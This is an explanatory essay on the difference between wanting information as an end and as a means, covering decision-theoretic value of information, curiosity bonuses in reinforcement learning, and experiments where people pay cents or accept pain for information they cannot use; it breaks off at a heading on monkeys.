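# Wanting information for its own sake, and curiosity built into AI agents to make them explore

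## What does it mean to want information for its own sake?

A person can open a sealed envelope because a choice depends on what is inside, or only because she wants to know. Decision theorists study information as something to use, and can calculate its value. Psychologists and economists study people and animals that look for information they cannot use, a habit most of them call curiosity. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have also built something they call curiosity into learning programs by giving them extra reward for encountering what is new or surprising. They do this to make the programs explore, which tends to make them better at their assigned tasks. It is harder to say whether the programs themselves want information as an end, as a means, or not at all.

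Suppose Marta has applied for two jobs. The first employer has made her an offer and wants an answer by Friday. On Wednesday a letter comes from the second employer, and she opens it at once because a better offer would change her reply. Now suppose she signed the first contract on Tuesday and cannot get out of it, but she opens the letter anyway. An observer would see her do the same thing in both cases.

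While Marta can still choose, the letter has what decision theorists call value of information, which is how much being able to act on the letter raises her expected payoff. After she signs, the information in the letter is noninstrumental. It can't change any payoff because she has no decision left to use it for.

### Ends and means

Philosophers distinguish intrinsic desires from instrumental ones. A person has an intrinsic desire for something when she wants it as an end, and an instrumental desire for it when she wants it because she believes it leads to something else she wants.

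A desire can be both intrinsic and instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well, partly for the child's sake and partly because he would sleep badly if the child were in trouble. A desire counts as intrinsic so long as some of the wanting is for the thing itself. When philosophers call a desire "instrumental" without qualification, they normally mean that it is merely instrumental, so the person wants the thing only as a means to a further end. Before signing, Marta may well have a mixed desire. She needs the letter for her decision, and she would also like to know what the second employer thought of her.

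The origin of instrumental desires is fairly uncontroversial. A person wants one thing, and comes to want another because she believes it would make the first more likely. If she is rational, she wants the second thing more the more she wants the first and the more useful the second seems. A merely instrumental desire therefore depends on a belief. If Marta becomes convinced that the letter cannot affect her reply to the first employer, a merely instrumental wish to read it should disappear, while an intrinsic wish should survive.

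A birdwatcher who wants knowledge about birds for its own sake also wants to know what has just flown past. Identifying that bird is part of knowing about birds, not a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the desire to identify it a realizer desire, meaning a desire for something that would count as an instance of what the person already wants intrinsically. Much everyday curiosity about particular facts may be of this sort.

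Nor does a person want information as an end just because she cannot use it in a decision. Marta, with her contract signed, may open the letter because the unopened envelope on the table bothers her. What she is after then is relief, and reading the letter is her means of getting it. (Philosophers also dispute whether a curious person is after an answer, a true belief or knowledge; "information" is loose enough to cover all of these.)

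### The psychologists' sense of "intrinsic"

In psychology, "intrinsic" usually describes a motive for doing an activity. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define intrinsic motivation as doing something "for its inherent satisfactions", and extrinsic motivation as doing it for some separable outcome, such as a grade or a parent's approval. Psychologists developed the idea in reaction to two theories that dominated their field from the 1940s to the 1960s. B. F. Skinner's theory attributed all behaviour to rewards such as food or money, and Clark Hull's attributed it to bodily drives such as hunger and whatever derives from them. Neither theory could easily explain why animals explored and played when nobody was rewarding them.

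The main laboratory measure of intrinsic motivation is called "free choice". An experimenter has people work on a task, rewarding only some of them, then tells them they are finished and leaves them alone in the room with the task and a few distractions. The experimenter assumes that they no longer have any outside reason to do the task, and so takes more time spent on it as a sign of more intrinsic motivation. As with Marta's signed contract, the idea is to take away the use and see what motivation remains. But the time a person spends on a puzzle doesn't show whether she enjoys working on it or wants the solution.

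People who want information as an end don't always enjoy getting it. A man who wants to know how his brother died may dread reading the coroner's report, get no pleasure from it, and have no plan to use what he learns. He wants the information as an end, but a definition based on enjoyment hardly fits him. A crossword solver may be the reverse case, because she loves the solving but turns down the completed grid if someone offers it.

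Curiosity is related to wanting information for its own sake, but researchers don't agree on exactly what counts as curiosity. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, class it as a form of intrinsic motivation but acknowledge that scientists have no agreed way to define it for experiments. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, say that the lack of an agreed line between what is and isn't curiosity is one of the things holding the field back. A report that an animal "is curious" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the experimenters measured.

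### How a reinforcement learner works

Machine learning has its own sense of "intrinsic", which makes sense only in the context of reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by trial and error. The program, or the part of it that picks actions, is called the agent, which doesn't imply that it has a mind. At each step the agent observes the current state of its surroundings and takes one of the available actions. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the surroundings move to a new state, often partly by chance. In a program that learns backgammon, the state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else.

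The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. For every state *s* and action *a*, a policy π gives the probability π(*s*, *a*) that the agent takes *a* in *s*. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent collects over time. Later rewards usually count for less in that total, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ, a number somewhat below 1.

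Most backgammon moves win nothing on the spot, so the agent needs some way to judge a move by what tends to come after it. Many agents do this by learning a value function, an estimate of the total future reward to expect from a state:

V(*s*) = the average, over what may happen from *s* onward, of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. A move that brings no reward now can still be the right one if it leads to a state with a high value.

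The agent's estimates come from its own experience, so an action it has never tried may be better than it looks. In the textbook illustration, an agent has 100 pulls to divide between two levers. Lever A is known to pay 5 each time. Lever B also pays a fixed amount, but the agent doesn't know whether it is 0, which has a probability of three in four, or 8, which has a probability of one in four. A pull of B is therefore worth 2 on average, and an agent with one pull left should choose A. Over 100 pulls, A earns 500. Trying B once and then staying with the better lever earns 495 if B pays 0 and 800 if it pays 8, for an average of about 571. An agent that always took the action with the best current estimate would never pull B, so it would never find out whether B pays 8.

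A little random experimenting is enough with two levers, but longer tasks are much harder to learn this way. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two coloured blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out only when the room is dark, the music is playing and the bell rings. To make this happen from scratch, the agent must take fourteen actions in the right order. It must turn on the light to see which block is blue, press that block to start the music, go back and turn the light off, then find the bell and kick the ball into it. If only the cry brings reward, an agent that starts with random actions will seldom receive any reward to learn from.

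Designers encode what they want an AI agent to do in a task reward. To make the agent explore, they add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for novelty, surprise or learning.

### What machine learning calls intrinsic reward

Machine learning researchers usually call the exploration bonus "intrinsic reward" and the task reward "extrinsic reward", because the agent itself computes the bonus from its record of what it has encountered so far, while the task supplies the other reward.

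Barto and Şimşek point out that location cannot really distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reward. In the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, the agent receives reward from a part of its environment called the critic. In an animal, the critic is in the head, where the brain converts a pat or a word of praise into a reward signal, so all reward would count as intrinsic. They therefore distinguish the two by purpose. Extrinsic reward comes from a function designed for one particular problem, such as dispatching elevators, and intrinsic reward from a function designed to help learning across a wide class of problems. This distinction is workable for engineers, but it depends on what the designers intended and not on what the agent wants, if it wants anything.

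Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, object to colleagues who treat "intrinsic" as another word for "internal". They adapt an example from Ryan and Deci about a child doing homework. If he works to avoid being punished by his parents, his motivation is external and extrinsic. If he works because he wants a certain career, his motivation is internal but still extrinsic, since he is doing the homework for the sake of something else. He is intrinsically motivated only if he works because he finds maths problems as much fun as a video game. *Improving the Survival Time of Multiagents in Social Dilemmas*, a machine-learning paper, confuses the two terms by equating intrinsic motivation with behaviour driven by internal reward, a standard the career-minded child would meet.

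Oudeyer and Kaplan prefer a definition from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who wrote in the 1960s. For Berlyne, intrinsic motivation depends mainly on properties such as novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity, which an organism can detect only by comparing pieces of information with one another. What the information is about makes no difference. By this definition, a robot is intrinsically motivated when it seeks out surprising sensor readings, whatever they measure, but not when it heads for its charger because its battery gauge reads low, even though the gauge is inside the robot.

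Philosophers would sort cases differently again. Hunger is one of Berlyne's standard sources of extrinsic motivation, yet a person can want the taste of a ripe peach purely as an end, which philosophers would call an intrinsic desire. So a machine-learning paper may be accurate, in its own sense of the term, when it describes an agent as intrinsically motivated, without showing whether the agent has an intrinsic desire for anything.

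The mathematics also can't tell us whether an agent wants information for its own sake. *On what motivates us* (Morris, Grehl and colleagues, 2022), a review of the human evidence, notes that intrinsically and extrinsically motivated behaviour are computationally similar, since both involve pursuing reward and avoiding punishment. In the simplest AI designs they are computationally identical, because the program adds the curiosity bonus to the task reward and the learning algorithm receives only the sum.

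### Behaviour, drive and value

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, draws a distinction that cuts across all this usage. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* he separates three things that people run together under the one name:

- behaviours that help a mind to figure out the world, such as noticing a surprise and staying with it until an explanation turns up;
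- a drive, which evolution used to get such behaviours out of humans;
- curiosity as part of what people find fun and care about for its own sake.

He argues that a mind could need the behaviours without caring about information for its own sake, because it might arrive at them by calculation. He offers survival as a parallel. A robot sent for coffee has to avoid trucks, since it cannot deliver the coffee if one hits it. It can work this out from the errand alone, without fearing death.

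*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides human curiosity further, into three parts that each require their own machinery in the brain. People have an impulse to investigate, they enjoy following it, and they approve of that enjoyment. The approval can extend to other species, as when someone feels some kinship with a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the trash.

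An intrinsic desire for information requires less than this. It does not require approval, because a man who cannot keep away from gossip about his neighbours may want to know it for no further purpose and still wish that he didn't. But it requires more than the outward behaviour, since Marta's behaviour was the same whether or not she had a use for the letter. Soares's middle item, the drive, is hard to classify because it might consist in an intrinsic desire, or it might be a mechanism that pushes an animal to investigate without the animal's wanting information in any richer sense. An exploration bonus resembles a drive in that somebody, or some process, put it there for what it leads to.

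Two questions remain. The first is how to tell whether an agent wants information for its own sake or for its uses, since both motives can produce the same act. The main way is to make the information useless and see whether the agent keeps looking for it. The second is what an agent acquires when its designers add a curiosity bonus. The designers want exploration as a means to the task, but the agent may not. It might have acquired an intrinsic desire for information, an instrumental one, or only a changed policy with no desire at all.

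## What is information worth to an agent that only wants to use it?

To show that an agent wants information beyond its usefulness, researchers first need to know how useful the information is. In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is how much it raises the agent's expected payoff. This equals the payoff of the best choice the agent could make after seeing the information, averaged over everything the information might turn out to be, minus the expected payoff of the best choice it could make without looking.

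Suppose Marta values the first job at 60 and the second at 80, on whatever scale she uses to compare jobs, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the letter contains an offer. If she turns down the first job and the second employer doesn't want her, she gets nothing. Without reading the letter, she should accept the first job, because turning it down is worth only 0.4 × 80 = 32 on average. If she reads the letter before deciding, she can take the second job when there is an offer and the first when there isn't, which is worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60 = 68 on average. Reading the letter is therefore worth 68 − 60 = 8 to her, and she should give up no more than that to read it.

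Now suppose the second job would be worth only 50. Marta is as unsure as before about what the letter says, and reading it would teach her just as much. But she would take the first job either way, so the letter is worth nothing to her. In general the value of information is zero when no signal the agent might receive would change its choice. ("Signal" is the usual word for whatever the agent observes.)

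Because the value of information is an average, useful information can still leave someone worse off on a particular day. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of a person who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she plans to stay in. Then she learns that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so she goes, but it is windy and she gets 6 instead of 8. Checking for rain was still a good idea, because it raised her average from 8 to about 9.3. Two times in three she would go out for an average of 10, and otherwise she would stay in for 8.

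### Where the idea came from

Philosophers came to the subject through a puzzle about evidence, whose history Torsell (2024) traces in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. In 1957 A. J. Ayer imagined someone betting on a racehorse. She can work out the horse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact together with everything else she knows. Both calculations may be correct, given the evidence they use. Ayer asked why she should rely on the one that uses more evidence, and thought that philosophers who treated probability as a logical relation between statements had no answer.

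In a 1967 note called "On the Principle of Total Evidence", the British statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who gathers free evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as someone who doesn't. In this account, evidence is worth having because it leads to better choices.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proved this before Good did. He left the proof among his papers when he died in 1930, and it was published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Ramsey showed that if a person acts as well as she can, the graph of her expected gain against the probability *p* she gives some proposition bends upwards. In Marta's original case, the graph is flat at 60 until the chance of an offer reaches 75%, then climbs to 80 at 100%. Evidence moves her from 40% to either 0% or 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the gains at those two points average 68, which is more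 than the 60 she can expect at 40%.

Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who had spent a year in Cambridge, published the first version in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved the result again in 1954. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) asked when one experiment is better than another for every possible decision. He called one experiment more informative than another if, for any decision, a statistician who runs the first can achieve any expected loss that the second allows. This holds whenever the second experiment's results are equivalent to the first's with random noise mixed in. Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked this way, so which one is worth more depends on the decision.

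In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard applied the idea to a company bidding for a contract without knowing its rivals' lowest bid. Knowing that bid is worth the extra profit the company could expect to make with it. Extra expected profit is not always the right measure for someone who dislikes risk. Decision analysts then use either the gain in expected utility or what *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* calls the buying price, the most a person should pay for the answer.

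### Good's theorem

The theorem concerns an ideal agent, one that always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Let *h* range over the facts that matter to the decision, *e* over the signals the agent might receive, and *a* over its available actions. *P*(*h*, *e*) is the probability that *h* is true and the signal is *e*, and *u*(*a*, *h*) is the payoff of taking *a* when *h* is true.

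An agent that doesn't look has to take the same action whatever the signal would have been. Its expected payoff is

max over *a* of [ Σₑ Σₕ *P*(*h*, *e*) *u*(*a*, *h*) ].

An agent that looks can choose a separate action for each signal, so it expects

Σₑ max over *a* of [ Σₕ *P*(*h*, *e*) *u*(*a*, *h*) ].

The two totals differ only in where the maximum is taken. For any one signal, the best action for that signal does at least as well as the action the agent would have taken without looking. This holds for every signal, so the second total is at least as large as the first, which proves the theorem. The second total is strictly larger if some signal with a probability above zero would give the agent a better option than its original choice.

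In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total after-tax income. If it can choose a different tax regime for each American state, it can do at least as well as with one national regime, because it could still choose the same regime for every state.

Information is "free" here if getting it takes no money or time and doesn't make the agent miss other opportunities. Otherwise, the agent can compare the gain with what it would give up, and look only if the gain is larger.

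The proof also needs several assumptions:

- The agent revises its probabilities by conditionalisation, which means that after learning *e* its new probability for *h* is its old probability for *h* given *e*.
- It knows in advance that it will do this and then choose the best action.
- Looking does not alter the facts or payoffs at stake.
- The possible signals divide up the possibilities without overlap, so that exactly one of them is true.

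Ahmed and Salow give an exception in which the signals overlap. An unmarked clock has one hand, which points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A person who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one place, so if it points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, although the true one is odd. Wherever the hand points, her evidence favours the wrong answer about whether its number is odd or even.

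Suppose she can buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even", each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. Before looking, she thinks each has a 50% chance of winning, so she should buy neither. After looking, she will think one of them has a two-in-three chance and buy it, and that bet will lose. She can work this out beforehand, so she should refuse to look even though looking is free. She could avoid the losing bet by reasoning backwards from her evidence only if she knew exactly what her evidence was, and Ahmed and Salow deny that she does. Some philosophers reject this description of the case.

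*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the everyday example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would prefer the novel, but if she first reads a plot summary that reveals the villain, the novel will no longer be much fun. Here learning changes what one of the options is worth to her. The theorem covers only what information does for an agent's choices, not any direct effect that knowing something has on the agent.

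Many people, unlike an ideal agent, prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, a pattern the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Pettigrew shows that someone with these preferences may pay to avoid free information.

Pettigrew also describes a version of the theorem, due to Graham Oddie, in which the payoff is the accuracy of the agent's beliefs. Gathering evidence never lowers their expected accuracy. An agent that wanted accurate beliefs for their own sake could therefore have a reason to read Marta's letter even after she had signed the contract, while an agent that only wanted a good job would not.

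### Paying for information with a pull of a lever

In the examples so far, the information came from a letter or a glance. A reinforcement learner often has to act to get information, and the action it would learn most from may bring less reward. A smaller version of the earlier lever problem lets us separate what the agent gives up from what it gains.

One lever always pays 0.5. There is a 0.3 probability that the other always pays 1 and a 0.7 probability that it always pays 0. The agent has *N* pulls in total and wants only the payouts.

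The first pull of the unknown lever earns 0.3 on average, so the agent gives up an average of 0.2 by trying it instead of the known lever. The agent then knows which lever is better. With probability 0.3 it will earn 1 on each remaining pull, and with probability 0.7 it will go back to the known lever and earn 0.5 on each. That averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 a pull, or 0.15 more than it would have earned without the information. With *N* − 1 pulls left, the information is worth 0.15(*N* − 1).

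| Pulls (*N*) | Always pulling the known lever | Trying the unknown lever first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 | +0.10 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 | +1.15 |

Exploring is worthwhile from *N* = 3, when the information is worth 0.3 and trying the unknown lever sacrifices 0.2 in expected reward. With ten pulls, the information is worth 1.35, and exploring raises the agent's expected total from 5 to 6.15. If the unknown lever is worth trying at all, the agent should try it immediately, because each delay leaves fewer pulls on which to use what it learns.

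On the last pull, the agent can no longer use what it learns, so the information is worth nothing and the agent should take the 0.5. An agent that knew the odds and still pulled the unknown lever would be giving up 0.2 to learn something it could not use. Either it made a mistake or it wants something other than the payouts.

### Many levers and no fixed end

Statisticians call these bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. In the 1970s the British statistician John Gittins found a way to solve problems with many partly understood levers without planning for every order in which the agent might try the levers. His solution applies when the pulls go on forever and later rewards count for less.

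Gittins gave each lever its own number, now known as the Gittins index. The index compares the lever with a single alternative that pays a fixed, known amount every time. It is the fixed amount at which an agent would be indifferent between trying the uncertain lever, with the option of switching later, and taking the fixed payment from the start. The best policy is always to pull the lever with the highest index.

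For the unknown lever above, call the fixed amount λ. With γ discounting later rewards as before, taking it forever is worth λ/(1 − γ). Trying the unknown lever gives a 0.3 chance of earning 1 forever and a 0.7 chance of earning nothing once and λ from then on. Setting the two equal gives

λ = 0.3 + 0.7γλ, so λ = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7γ).

If γ is 0, the agent gives future payouts no weight and the index is 0.3, the lever's average payout. If γ is 0.9, the index is about 0.81, so the agent should try the unknown lever even over a guaranteed 0.8 per pull. The difference comes entirely from the agent being able to act on what it learns from the first pull.

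Gittins's solution requires that pulling one lever neither changes the others nor gives any information about them. Most tasks don't meet this condition. A robot that walks down a corridor to see what is there has also moved, and has to walk back if it finds nothing.

### Planning over one's own future beliefs

A more general method is to treat what the agent has learned so far as part of its current state. This makes the task a Bayes-adaptive decision problem, an idea that goes back to work by Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba in 1959. An ordinary state might be the robot's position, while the Bayes-adaptive state also includes its whole history of observations, actions and rewards. That history determines how likely the robot should think each possible layout of the building is. An action can then lead to a better state by moving the robot, by teaching it something, or both.

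In the lever problem the levers never change, so the only things that vary are the number of pulls left and what the agent knows. Suppose *n* pulls remain. If the agent knows that the unknown lever pays 1, its prospects are worth *n*. If it knows that the lever pays 0, they are worth 0.5*n*. If it doesn't know, trying the lever is worth

0.3 × *n* + 0.7 × 0.5(*n* − 1) = 0.65*n* − 0.35,

which is 6.15 when *n* is 10. No term in this calculation rewards the agent for learning. It explores because the states in which it knows more are, on average, states from which it can collect more reward.

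Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, say that the best policy in such a problem must "plan through its own learning". Their example is a caterpillar that has hatched on a weed. It can eat there for a certain reward of 21, or lose 5 by crawling to a nearby bush, which has a one in ten chance of being a richer source of food. If the bush is empty, the caterpillar can crawl back to the weed and stay there. The trip is worthwhile only if later meals count for enough. An ideal agent explores only when it expects to gain by it, so it may spend its whole life on the weed without finding out that the bush was better.

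Lidayan and colleagues measure the value of information after the agent has learned it. They subtract the reward the agent could have expected in the same place with its initial beliefs from the reward it can expect now. Bad news can therefore have a negative value, because the initial beliefs were too hopeful. Information from hours of watching television is worth nothing if it cannot help the agent get more reward, even though it may add a lot to the agent's history. Searching an empty part of a maze is worth something, because it leaves the agent less of the maze to search.

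### Why designers need substitutes

If an agent could solve its Bayes-adaptive problem exactly, it would explore just as much as was worthwhile, and its designers wouldn't need to encourage exploration. The number of states makes this hard. The lever problem is easy because the agent learns everything it needs to know from a single pull. Suppose instead that each lever gives a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with odds the agent doesn't know. The agent now has to count the wins and losses on each lever. With up to 100 pulls, two such levers give about 4.6 million possible combinations of counts, which a computer can handle, but ten levers give about 3 × 10²², which is far too many.

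The Gittins index gets around this for independent levers by evaluating each one separately, but tasks in general have no such shortcut. If an agent has ten possible actions at each step, and each can lead to ten different observations, the number of possible histories grows a hundredfold with every step. After twenty steps there are 10⁴⁰, and a single video game can last for thousands of steps. The agent can merge histories that leave it with the same beliefs, but in a complicated environment far too many usually remain.

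Before it starts, the agent also needs a probability for every environment it might be in. A designer can write these down for a problem with two levers, but nobody knows how to do so for every building a robot might enter. Lidayan and colleagues point out that even when designers have useful knowledge, it can be hard to program into a neural network before training.

Common reinforcement learning algorithms do not directly account for the value of information. Some designers make up for this with an exploration bonus, which the agent receives whether or not it ever uses what it learns. Others train an agent on so many related tasks that it learns to explore for the task reward alone.

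## Do people and animals pay for information they cannot use?

In the lever problem, an agent that pulls the unknown lever on its last turn gives something up for information it can no longer use. Economists, psychologists and biologists have tested people and animals in similar situations, and many of the subjects do the same. People have accepted pain to learn how much they won on a coin flip whose outcome they couldn't change. Hungry starlings have given up most of their food for a signal showing whether food was coming.

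### How to make information useless

An experimenter can make information useless by fixing the outcome before the subject chooses anything and giving her no later decision that depends on the outcome. In the strictest designs, the subject eventually learns the outcome whatever she chooses, so she decides only whether to learn it now or in half a minute. If learning it now costs money, a subject who wants only money should wait.

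Marta's letter meets the first two conditions once she has signed the contract. It fails the third, because if she throws the letter away she will never know what was in it. In some of the experiments below, people who turn down the information never learn it either, so these experiments test whether people want to know something at all, not whether they want to know it sooner.

Even a slight use for the information can spoil the test. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) point out that early news about future income helps someone who has no special taste for information, because she can adjust what she spends now. A clean test therefore has to use news about her future consumption, not just her income. Most laboratory lotteries avoid the problem because the prizes are a few cents and the delays a few seconds, so nobody has any spending to plan.

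The waiting time matters too. If choosing the information also ended the trial sooner, impatient subjects would choose it for that reason.

### Preferring to know early

In Good's theorem, an agent that looks does better only because it can choose a separate action for each signal. With no action left to choose, the maximum drops out of both totals. Let *u*(*h*) be the payoff if *h* is true, and *P*(*h* | *e*) the probability of *h* given the signal *e*. An agent that receives the signal early expects

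Σₑ *P*(*e*) Σₕ *P*(*h* | *e*) *u*(*h*),

and an agent that waits expects Σₕ *P*(*h*) *u*(*h*). These are the same number, because the probabilities the agent might have after the signal average out to the ones it had before. An agent that maximises expected utility, and whose utility depends only on payoffs, is therefore indifferent to free early news and will pay nothing for it.

Economists call getting the news early "early resolution of uncertainty". In 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus published a theory that allows people to prefer it, and Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, extended the theory to sequences of decisions. In a simplified version with one payment, the agent applies a second function, φ, to whatever it expects at the time when news could arrive:

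Σₑ *P*(*e*) φ( Σₕ *P*(*h* | *e*) *u*(*h*) ).

If the graph of φ is a straight line, the agent is indifferent as before. If the graph bends upwards, the agent prefers to know early, and if it bends downwards, the agent prefers to know late.

Suppose a lottery pays 20 cents or nothing with equal probability, and φ squares its input. Without news, the person expects 10 cents, which φ turns into 100. With news, she expects either 20 cents or nothing, which φ turns into 400 or 0, an average of 200. She would still choose the news if it cost her 5 cents of any win, since 15² and 0 average 112.5, which is more than 100. If it cost 6 cents, the average would be 98, and she would rather wait.

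Ramsey's graph of expected gain also bends upwards, but only because the person can change her choice in response to the evidence. In Kreps and Porteus's theory, the bend comes from the person's tastes, and it remains even when she has no choice left to make.

In *Intrinsic Preference for Information* (1997), Grant, Kajii and Polak describe an agent with an intrinsic preference for information as one that values it "for itself". In the 1998 journal version, they show that an agent can have this preference without obeying expected utility. The preference is intrinsic only in the sense that it does not depend on using the information to make plans, so a person who wanted early news to calm her nerves would have it too.

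Economists have also tried to estimate how strong the preference is. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes Towards the Timing of the Resolution*, call the value a person places on early resolution the "timing premium". Meissner and Pfeiffer cite simulations of an economy with occasional disasters that imply a premium of 17%. They found no measurements to compare it with, so they ran a laboratory experiment.

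Economic models are a poor guide to how much people would pay to learn something sooner, because many of them tie attitudes to timing to other attitudes. In *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) repeat Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin's 1989 warning that attitudes to timing seem tied to risk aversion and to willingness to shift consumption from one period to another. A premium for early information calculated from such a model may therefore reflect how people feel about risk. Offering people a direct choice between knowing now and knowing later is a better test.

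### Paying in cents

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, offered that choice to 80 staff and students at the University of Melbourne, 40 in each of two experiments. On each trial, a lottery paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal probability. While they waited for the result, participants chose one of two sets of five cards and watched the cards turn over, one every three seconds. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss. In the other set, the colours were unrelated to the result. The experimenters told participants that the results were already fixed and that their choice of cards could not affect them. The result appeared at the same time whichever set they chose.

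The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted only from a win. Someone who paid 5 cents would get 15 cents or nothing instead of 20 cents or nothing. Paying could never leave her with more money, so no attitude to risk could give her a reason to do it.

In the first experiment, participants chose the informative set on 43.95% of trials and gave up 2.87% of the available winnings. Always choosing it would have cost them 11.25%. They chose it on well over half of trials when it was free and less often as the price rose, though individuals differed widely.

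Even at 5 cents, participants sometimes chose the informative set, but a few accidental choices could explain that. Bennett and colleagues therefore fitted a model of someone who cares only about money and sometimes makes mistakes. It predicted too few informative choices for every participant. A model in which people dislike remaining uncertain fitted 37 of the 40 participants better. Participants also chose the information about as often at the end of the session as at the beginning, so they were not merely learning how the task worked.

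People might also have preferred the informative set because it kept them occupied, while they stopped paying attention to the meaningless cards. On about one trial in ten, the experimenters replaced a card with a white X, and participants had to press a key within 1.5 seconds or lose a dollar. Participants caught the X about equally often in both sets. This makes boredom a less likely explanation, although people can watch for an X and still find one set duller.

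In the second experiment, the cards turned over every 1, 3 or 5 seconds. The new participants chose the informative set on 42.89% of trials and gave up 2.75% of their available winnings, results very close to the first group's. They chose the informative set slightly more often when the cards turned over faster.

### Paying in pain

*When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people would accept pain, and not just the loss of a few cents, to get information they could not use. Its 40 participants each watched a series of coin flips. The coin had a red side and a blue side, and one was worth more points than the other. Participants could see the two amounts but not which color each belonged to. To find out before the flip, they had to accept a burst of heat on the forearm. The experimenters had already found the temperatures that each participant rated as low, moderate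 and high pain, which averaged 38.3°C, 42.0°C and 45.8°C.

Participants accepted high pain on nearly half of the trials where they had to endure it to get the information. They refused more often as the pain increased. They accepted more often when the coin was worth more on average, and when the two amounts were further apart, although neither made the information more useful. Refusing did not shorten the trial, and the experimenters added the winnings to the participant's total either way.

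However, participants were choosing whether to know at all, as Marta was, rather than when to know. Those who refused the heat saw which colour had come up, but never learned how many points it had earned them.

Bode, Jiwa and colleagues (2023), in *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*, used a similar coin task to test whether stress changes how much people will pay. They asked 34 participants to hold a hand in ice water for three minutes while an experimenter watched and a camera pointed at their faces. Another 33 used warm water and had no camera. On each of 75 coin flips, participants then bid between 0 and 5 cents to learn what they had won.

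The computer drew a hidden price for each flip. A participant whose bid was at least that high paid the price, not her bid, and saw the amount. Anyone who bid less saw question marks. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the information is worth to them. If they bid more, they might have to buy it for more than it is worth to them, and if they bid less, they might miss it at a price they would have been glad to pay.

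The ice water raised participants' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, but Bode and colleagues found no effect on their bids. So people's willingness to pay does not seem to depend much on how stressed they are at the time, though a small effect could go undetected in groups of this size.

### Clicking the pens

In *Knowledge and surprise*, Nagel (2023) describes a 2016 experiment in which Hsee and Ruan left people in a room with trick pens. Ten pens had red stickers and always gave a mildly painful electric shock when clicked. Ten had green stickers and never gave a shock. Ten had yellow stickers and might do either. Nobody told participants to click the pens, but they clicked more yellow pens than red and green pens combined. Nagel points out that someone who was only bored and wanted variety could have got it more easily by choosing red and green pens at will.

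The pens are weaker evidence than the lotteries. Clicking a yellow pen may cause a shock as well as reveal whether the battery works, so a person might enjoy the gamble without caring about the battery. In Bennett and colleagues' task, by contrast, the choice of cards did not affect whether a participant won.

### When people would rather wait

In *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, Nielsen described the same kind of choice to participants in two ways. They paid for early information when she described it as information about the result of a single lottery. They paid to avoid it when she described the choice as a compound lottery, meaning a lottery whose prizes are chances in a further lottery.

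Kreps and Porteus's theory has trouble explaining this. The formula above contains only probabilities, payoffs and the time at which news arrives, which are the same under either description. With a single φ, it therefore cannot predict that a person will want early news in one case and late news in the other.

People also care about what kind of news they might get. Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond, in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, found that people strongly prefer positively skewed information, which makes them nearly certain when the news is good but leaves them some doubt when it is bad. Gauriot, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"*, reran the analysis for all three laboratory experiments and both field experiments, tried other statistical tests, and reached the same conclusions. They did not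 repeat the experiments with new participants.

### Monkeys

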